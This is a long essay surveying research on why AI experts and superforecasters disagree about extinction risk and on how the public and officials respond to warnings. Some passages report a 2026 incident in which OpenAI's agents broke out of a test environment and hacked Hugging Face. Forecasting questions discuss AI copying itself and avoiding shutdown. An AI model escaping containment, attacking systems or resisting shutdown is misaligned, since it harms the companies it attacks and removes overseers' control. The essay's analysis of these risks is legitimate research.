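The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. AI experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, discussed them in teams and revised their estimates. On long-run questions, the institute rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' estimates, which avoided having to score forecasts of extinction. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. The economist Ezra Karger said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that policy debates about these risks rely on forecasts that people seldom state. The institute wanted to make those forecasts explicit.

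*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, even though both had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons, biological threats and every other extinction risk in the tournament, but the gap was much larger for AI.

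Critics had several explanations for the lack of movement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Another writer reported that people posted fewer comments as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted that he was not ready to explain why he disagreed with people who thought recent AI progress was hype, because he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held that view.

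In one of the tournament's short-run forecasts, both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This is a small point in the experts' favour, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction. A forecaster can misjudge how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The two groups also often made the same near-term predictions about AI while disagreeing about extinction, and the results of those shared predictions can't show which group to trust about 2100.

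### Sceptics and believers try again

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study to answer the critics, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasons well. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject and were expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

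The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The forecasts below are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

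| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move either way. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

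The debate explains little of even that fall. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because politicians and the public were taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and the last gave no reason. A comparison group that followed the same news without joining the debate would have made it easier to isolate the effect of the arguments.

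The study's narrow definition of existential catastrophe made the move from catastrophe to takeover possible. The term covered only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Permanent rule by machines over billions of living people would not have counted. But the definition can't explain most of the gap, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

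Small shifts in belief like these are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely abandoned their original theory. So the small change in the AI forecasts is not a sign that arguments over AI are unusual.

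### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two groups might have misunderstood each other's arguments, expected different events by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or held different views of how the world works in general.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the study, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. Both groups said the sceptics' case rested on the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everybody, and the lack of real examples to support the theory. Both said the case for worry rested on fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and commercial pressure to be careless.

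Several sceptics argued that extinction needs a long series of unlikely steps. One concerned participant replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival also needs many things to go right. Carlsmith's chain of premises has the same difficulty, because whether it makes catastrophe look unlikely depends on which outcome a forecaster treats as normal.

After a median of 80 hours' work, the sceptics had very likely heard the case for concern, though being able to repeat an argument doesn't prove that someone appreciates its strength. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and three of the eleven in the concerned group said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

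### What would change their minds?

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main issue. Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, participants estimated how likely an event was by 2030 and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the implied risk if the event did not happen.

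A good crux is both reasonably likely to happen and important to the forecast. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being switched off. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't, because 35% of 28 plus 65% of 15.7 is about 20. This is a fairly good crux for her, since either outcome would change her estimate.

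The same arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that events will raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%. Hardly any question about the next few years could therefore be a strong crux for such a person.

The table gives the median answers for some of the cruxes. Each pair of figures shows first the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens, then the risk if it doesn't.

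| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their P(doom) | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
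| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| An enforced international pause lasts at least six months | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The question about evaluators, which named the organisation now called METR or a similar group as the judge, was one of the best for bringing the groups together. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap in a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 (roughly 5%). The sceptics distrusted theory but would take a demonstration seriously, while the concerned group would be reassured if several more years passed without one.

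The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is closer to what the sceptics asked for than any thought experiment is. But breaking into a company is different from acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, so the attack alone doesn't answer their question. The question is also ambiguous, because avoiding shutdown "in the wild" might mean renting servers from several companies so that one copy survives when another goes down, or breaking into secure data centres, which is much harder.

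Each group's best crux was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, cared most about the opinion of superforecasters. The concerned group cared most about the opinions of five alignment researchers, including Neel Nanda. If three of the five became much less worried, the median sceptic would not change their view at all. Relying on people you trust can be sensible, because a change of mind by one of them suggests that they have learned something important. But a new expert warning may then do little to persuade people who don't already trust that kind of expert.

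Several popular talking points were poor cruxes. The typical member of either group would not change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year, if AI became a partisan issue, or if the government made testing compulsory. On testing, participants were mostly reporting how learning of such a law would change their estimates, not what effect the law itself would have. A testing law could reduce the risk but also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough for Congress to act, and the two effects might cancel out.

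These numbers come from very few people, who often had only ten minutes for each question. One crux was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% in a quick version of the question and 17% in a version that allowed about an hour. The difference might come from the wording or from the extra time to think. A disaster would show that AI is dangerous, but people with more time might also consider that it could frighten governments into controlling AI. Either way, reporting the results to decimal places makes the order of the cruxes look more certain than it is.

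Participants also did not say how they would react to several of these events together. Even if one crux explains only 5% of the disagreement, several surprises before 2030 could together explain much more. The study therefore shows that no single near-term event on its list would resolve the disagreement, but it does not show that near-term evidence hardly matters.

### Disagreement about the long run

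The two groups were closer on very long-run questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The median forecast was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group.

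80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* concludes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is fair, but the sceptics agree partly because the question was broader. It covered a much wider range of outcomes than existential catastrophe, over a period long enough for unlikely events to happen.

The groups still disagreed widely about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This might include a future in which people happily left decisions to trustworthy machines, so the dates are not quite forecasts of danger. But the 405-year gap helps explain how the groups could agree that powerful AI is coming and disagree about extinction this century. The sceptics expected time to notice problems and correct them. They also thought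 machines would need physical capabilities, not just intelligence, to do so much harm.

### Is it ignorance?

The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew the arguments well, but most AI researchers do not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field wrote to 1,090 AI experts and surveyed 111, most of them academics, about how well they knew various technical terms. He found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 33% for the alignment problem and 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but its results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

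Field found two clusters of belief in the answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group also wanted to develop advanced AI sooner and knew less AI safety vocabulary.

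The clusters are probably less distinct than they sound. Field identified them from correlations between individual statements, and the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly along a line from relaxed to worried. Many people gave mixed answers. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

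Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, as Field suggests, but the correlation could have other explanations.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, and that reading about AI safety never changes anyone's mind. Three-quarters of the worried researchers read about it because it interests them, and so do a quarter of the others. That makes 350 readers, of whom 150 (43%) are worried. Among the 650 who haven't read anything about it, only 50 (8%) are worried. A survey would find a strong link between knowledge and worry even though the arguments had persuaded nobody.

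A third factor can also lead people both to read about AI safety and to take its conclusions seriously. People who enjoy abstract reasoning about machines that don't exist yet, for example, may be more likely to do both. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's similar distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which starts from the limits of very advanced systems.

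Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and they alone could account for much of the correlation. They were less likely than the others to say that the risks are overstated, by almost one and a half standard deviations. If they were also one and a half standard deviations more familiar with the term, the two differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among everyone else. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded Field's work.

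The survey also tested familiarity with terms, and people can be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. That is close to the main claim of instrumental convergence, so at least one in seven respondents held the belief without knowing much about the term.

Field also ran a randomised test of whether reading changes minds. Each participant read one of four passages: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance,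 and Aschenbrenner's scenario was no more persuasive than the other passages.

This result is weak evidence about whether the arguments work. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. By a rough calculation, a text would have needed to move readers by more than half a point on the five-point scale to have a good chance of showing a significant effect. The most effective message in the climate experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues raised belief by the equivalent of less than a tenth of a point on that scale. Field's test could easily have missed an effect several times that size. Most readers also already agreed that researchers should be concerned, so some had little room to agree more strongly. And five minutes of reading may change someone's mind less than a long conversation does.

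### Or different views of how the world works?

The adversarial collaboration suggests that the deeper disagreement is about what kind of evidence to trust. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing than the sceptics to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

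Under Bayes' rule, raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. Five independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each would be more than enough. But if the sceptic gives every theoretical argument a ratio of only 1.1, the same five arguments raise the estimate to just 0.19%, however well the sceptic understands them.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes it harder to treat lasting disagreement as normal. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior probabilities can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. The participants saw one another's forecasts and still disagreed, so either they had different priors or at least some of them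 were not reasoning as the theorem requires. Different priors are likely, but pride and group loyalty could have the same effect, and the forecasts don't show which explanation is right.

"Worldview" can also be just a label for whatever the researchers couldn't explain. It is a better explanation if it also predicts something else. There is some evidence that it does, since the XPT experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every extinction risk, not just AI. But the experts on each threat may have chosen their field because they were already worried about it.

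The evidence that sceptics don't simply lack exposure to the arguments comes from an unusual group. The adversarial collaboration recruited sceptics who still put the risk below 1% after months of debate in the XPT, which excluded anyone the arguments could easily persuade. Many of those who remained were unlikely to change their minds in a second round. Gates's interviewees were much more like ordinary AI researchers, and many of them accepted the arguments the first time they heard them.

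Whether explaining the arguments changes experts' minds probably depends on the expert. Many researchers have never thought much about the arguments, and a good explanation could change what they believe, though not always towards more worry. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as respondents overall, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main source of scepticism. Explaining the arguments again is unlikely to persuade committed sceptics, who are more likely to respond to demonstrations or to superforecasters changing their minds.

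Experts may not need to change their estimates to support precautions. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own forecasts alarming, and one said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

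## How does the public respond to warnings of catastrophe?

Most people have thought much less about AI risk than the experts in these studies, so a warning can change their beliefs more. Officials have reason to care if it does, because voters can vote them out for ignoring an issue. Ruth Dalby, the invented senator, can safely put off a bill that nobody in her state mentions. But if thousands of constituents write to her about it, and some say it will decide their vote, she could lose the next election by delaying.

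In surveys, people already favour caution about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. They chose rules that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than rules that did the opposite, and this preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. The difference between the two kinds of rules was statistically significant in every country except China.

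But people can approve of a rule without caring much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The paper argues that lobbyists and other insiders largely decide policy on issues the public ranks this low. A campaign for AI safety therefore has to win people's agreement and also get them to care enough that politicians notice.

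### What a single warning does

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), by Hou, Hao and colleagues, tested whether one reading session can change people's views. They recruited Americans online and kept the answers of 815. Of these, 97 had read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. The rest had read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, some of which described the systems as if they were people who think and decide.

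The warnings substantially changed readers' views on questions such as whether humans could lose control of AI. Describing a system as if it were a person made little or no difference. Over a single session, an article's claims seem to matter far more than this kind of language, which critics worry frightens the public.

These participants were unusually attentive. Hou and colleagues paid them $16.50 each and discarded answers from anyone who failed a comprehension test, so the result applies to people who had heard and understood the warning.

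*Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's account of a pilot study, reports a more dramatic result. After an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risk, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But the pilot relied on people's own reports of how they had changed, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the person asking would like.

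Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids that problem and shows a smaller effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed some participants five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity and others none. In two experiments, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is a real change for a minute or two of reading, but too small to move many people from unconcerned to alarmed.

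### An evening at Harvard

A live event gives a speaker much more time. In March 2026 about 180 people attended a public book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

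*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and newcomers' estimates changed most.

| How much they had already heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
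|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This fits the earlier evidence that people can be persuaded when they first hear an argument, while committed experts hardly change their minds. But people rated their own expertise, and did so only after the talk. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and the other eight didn't change theirs, which is too little evidence to show that the talk made experts more skeptical.

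The audience was also far from typical of the public. They had chosen to attend an event about a book with "everyone dies" in the title. Before Soares spoke, they already put the risk at about 50%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who dislike the subject probably didn't attend, so the study can't show how they would have reacted.

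The survey also had no control group, such as people who answered the questions twice without hearing the talk or who heard a sceptic instead. Some of the rise may therefore have come from spending an hour thinking about extinction, or from feeling that it was polite to give a higher answer. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who took that survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Individual changes are also imprecise because people chose between ranges. A change from 59% to 61% would count as a rise of 20 points, while a change from 41% to 59% would not count at all.

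Soares and Kestin, who wrote the study, had both been on stage at the event. Soares has an interest in showing that his case persuades people. They openly discuss most of the study's weaknesses, but a team with no part in the event would be better placed to repeat the study.

The audience also became more confident in their estimates, and the newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The paper takes this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally be a reason for concern, since an hour with one speaker is a poor basis for greater confidence about a question on which specialists disagree widely.

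### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

The sceptics' distraction argument applies even to warnings that persuade people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the distraction hypothesis. In 2024 they tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Besides the extinction headlines, they prepared a set about present harms and a set about benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ more in content than in tone. If the hypothesis were right, the extinction headlines should have lowered people's ratings of present harms.

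Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings of extinction make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment tested the same question and showed no effect. The drop in the second experiment was probably due to chance, but the results are less certain than the paper's title suggests.

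In the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. They expected both to be about equally serious if they happened. So people mostly thought extinction would not happen, rather than dismissing it as unimportant.

The researchers don't seem to have wanted to defend talk of extinction. Hoes called the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, as quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

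These experiments measured concern, and a person can be highly concerned about two problems at once, whereas legislatures have limited time for hearings and regulators have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for that worry in the political evidence they collected, but this evidence was much less direct than an experiment. Critics of extinction warnings would do better to examine budgets and committee timetables than public concern.

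### Jobs, children and the end of the world

Warnings that don't distract people may still fail to make them act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw four at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times.

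Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last of the six topics overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, and they want rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But they had already identified jobs and children as promising themes in earlier research.

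Their method measures which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Suppose 12 in 100 people would write to their representative after seeing a message about jobs, 10 after seeing one about extinction, and 5 after seeing no message. The extinction message could come last in every comparison and still double the number of letters. It could also get the same scores if it discouraged people from writing.

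The test also doesn't show that the public ignores catastrophe in general. The theme of attacks with weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality, a problem people already live with. The test included only three messages about extinction, and better wording might have helped that theme, since one badly received sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction might be a hard subject: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly on warnings about AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample because it affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear weapons had already destroyed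 two cities and that millions of people still remembered the bombing of the Second World War.

If warnings about AI fail to convince people because they lack experience of the harm, a real incident should make the warnings more convincing. The consultancy Engagious had an unplanned chance to examine this in the summer of 2026, when it ran dial tests in focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one in late July and one in August.

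The first script supported its case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, more was known about the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants had not heard about the attack. Engagious reports that many were horrified and that the change had a sizable persuasive effect. Several compared the attack to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

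Engagious now recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face attack, warning of future catastrophe and proposing specific rules, in that order. Before it began, it already expected a similar order to work, and it doesn't report trying the catastrophe first. The second script also had other changes, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and a claim that AI is dehumanising, which replaced the claim that it makes people dumber. The attack may well have made the difference, but these tests can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

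Engagious is a message-testing company, and its summary doesn't include who funded this work or the number of participants. Focus groups are useful for finding out why an argument annoys people, but they are poor evidence of how large an effect it would have across the country.

### Saying and signing

None of these results shows what people would do after the study ended. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* by giving people real petitions to sign. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The Italian province of Bolzano funded the research, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin pays one author's salary.

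The experiment was about AI, automation and jobs, and did not mention catastrophe. Participants read either no statement or one by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects. The pessimist promised policies to protect workers. Participants then said whether they thought politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

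Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly change people's willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about three points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements.

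About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition. About one in fourteen of them did, which was roughly 340 people, or around 3% of the sample.

The gap probably exaggerates people's indifference. The petition link appeared only at the end of the survey, because the polling company would not allow it earlier, and people had to sign publicly on another website. But anyone who wants to write to a senator faces similar small obstacles. Three per cent of adults would also be a lot of signatures. The researchers estimate 6.8 million in the United States, though a real campaign could not send every adult a link.

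The people who signed a petition were different from those who only said they would. Among participants who read no statement, more than a quarter of those willing to sign something chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12% of the real signatures, compared with 52% for the balanced petition and 36% for the pessimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to what each person had read, so they couldn't tell which statement moved people to act.

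The results for the pessimistic statement are a problem for campaigners who want to lead with jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people call jobs the most motivating subject, but the pessimistic statement, a warning about jobs, made people want more from politicians without making them any readier to sign. The two studies used different wording and took place a year apart, but the focus groups in the later one suggest a reason for the difference. People often saw a threat to their job as their own problem to solve, such as by retraining, and rarely connected it to politics.

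The effect on opinion didn't last either. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statement someone had read made no detectable difference to the policies they wanted. To have a lasting effect, a campaign would have to keep repeating its message or give people a reason to keep thinking about it.

### Frightening people usefully

Public health researchers have studied frightening messages, which they call fear appeals, for much longer. In 2015 the psychologists Tannenbaum, Albarracín and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles. On average, the frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. By the same rough conversion as for O'Keefe's reviews, that is the difference between persuading 57 and 43 people in a hundred.

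Fear-based messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts this with a 2013 analysis of six studies, in which the threat had an effect only when people felt able to make the change. The two analyses disagree about whether fear alone has an effect, but both suggest that a warning should include something people can do. Albarracín advised against relying only on fear, saying in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that training people in the skills they need to change would probably work better in most situations.

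*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute over whether frightening messages work. Critics argue that they make people defensive and succeed only in rare cases. Evidence about behaviour is much scarcer than evidence about attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many did.

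Health campaigns also have an advantage over AI campaigns because they can warn people about a danger that those people can reduce themselves, for example by quitting smoking. A voter who is afraid of AI can't stop a company from training a model. They can at most ask the government to act, which will seem pointless if they expect the government to fail. In Engagious' focus groups, conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

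Surveys disagree about how much this distrust matters. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, as were people who saw greater risks. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and agreement that AI needs regulation. The different questions may explain this, since people need more trust in officials to let them ban a technology than to agree that it needs some rules.

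### Which danger should come first?

People who would lead with extinction can point to evidence that the message changes beliefs. At Harvard, in the reading experiment by Hou and colleagues and in the headline experiments, some people became more worried after hearing the case. Campaigners who would lead with nearer harms mostly measure which messages people find compelling or say would make them act. Both can be right, because a message can change someone's estimate of a distant danger without making it their priority. Neither side has shown that its approach produces more letters, votes or signatures.

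The choice also affects which laws a campaign gets. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to compulsory testing, outside audits and legal liability, which could later protect people from larger dangers. Campaigners who are mainly worried about extinction have good reason to fear that the resulting laws would do little to prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the laws could go no further than age limits and parental controls. Even compulsory testing might help less than they hope, since checking how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager doesn't show whether a model would break out of a test environment.

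Advocates of moderate measures may not need to convince the public that AI could cause human extinction. In the first round of its focus groups, Engagious found support for all six rules it proposed, both among people who feared a catastrophe and among those who didn't. The rules included government tests for risky systems and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Halting the development of more capable AI would be much harder to justify by pointing to present harms, because it would also delay products that people want.

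Starting with nearer harms, such as job losses, and then describing a real incident seems to be the better way to get the public's attention, though the evidence comes mainly from stated preferences and focus groups of unknown size. Job losses give people a reason to listen, but they are almost no evidence of whether AI could escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that it could, so listeners who become more worried after hearing about it are responding to evidence as well as presentation. A campaigner who moves from job losses to extinction without describing an incident or making an argument may still persuade people, but gives them no better reason to believe the warning.

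## What persuades policymakers who are briefed on the risk?

Campaigners can take their case straight to officials instead of going through the public. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which covers 2,150 municipalities in Brazil, is one of the best experimental studies of whether officials act on what they hear. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn what studies had found about programmes for young children. They valued larger studies more, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the results.

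In a second experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence that sending taxpayers reminder letters is a simple and effective policy. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy.

Reminder letters are close to an ideal case for turning persuasion into action, because they cost little and a mayor can send them without persuading anyone else, whereas a legislator who becomes convinced that superintelligence is dangerous has no step that easy to take.

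Officials can also misread evidence. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) showed results from evaluations of development programmes to policymakers, people who run such programmes, and researchers. The policymakers had the most optimistic expectations beforehand and were the most certain of them, although they said they knew the programmes less well. Participants overall changed their minds more after good news than bad, and paid relatively little attention to how precise a result was. Suppose two studies find that a programme raises test scores by five points, one with a margin of error of one point and the other with a margin of fifteen. These participants would have given the two studies more similar weight than they should, since the first is far more precise.

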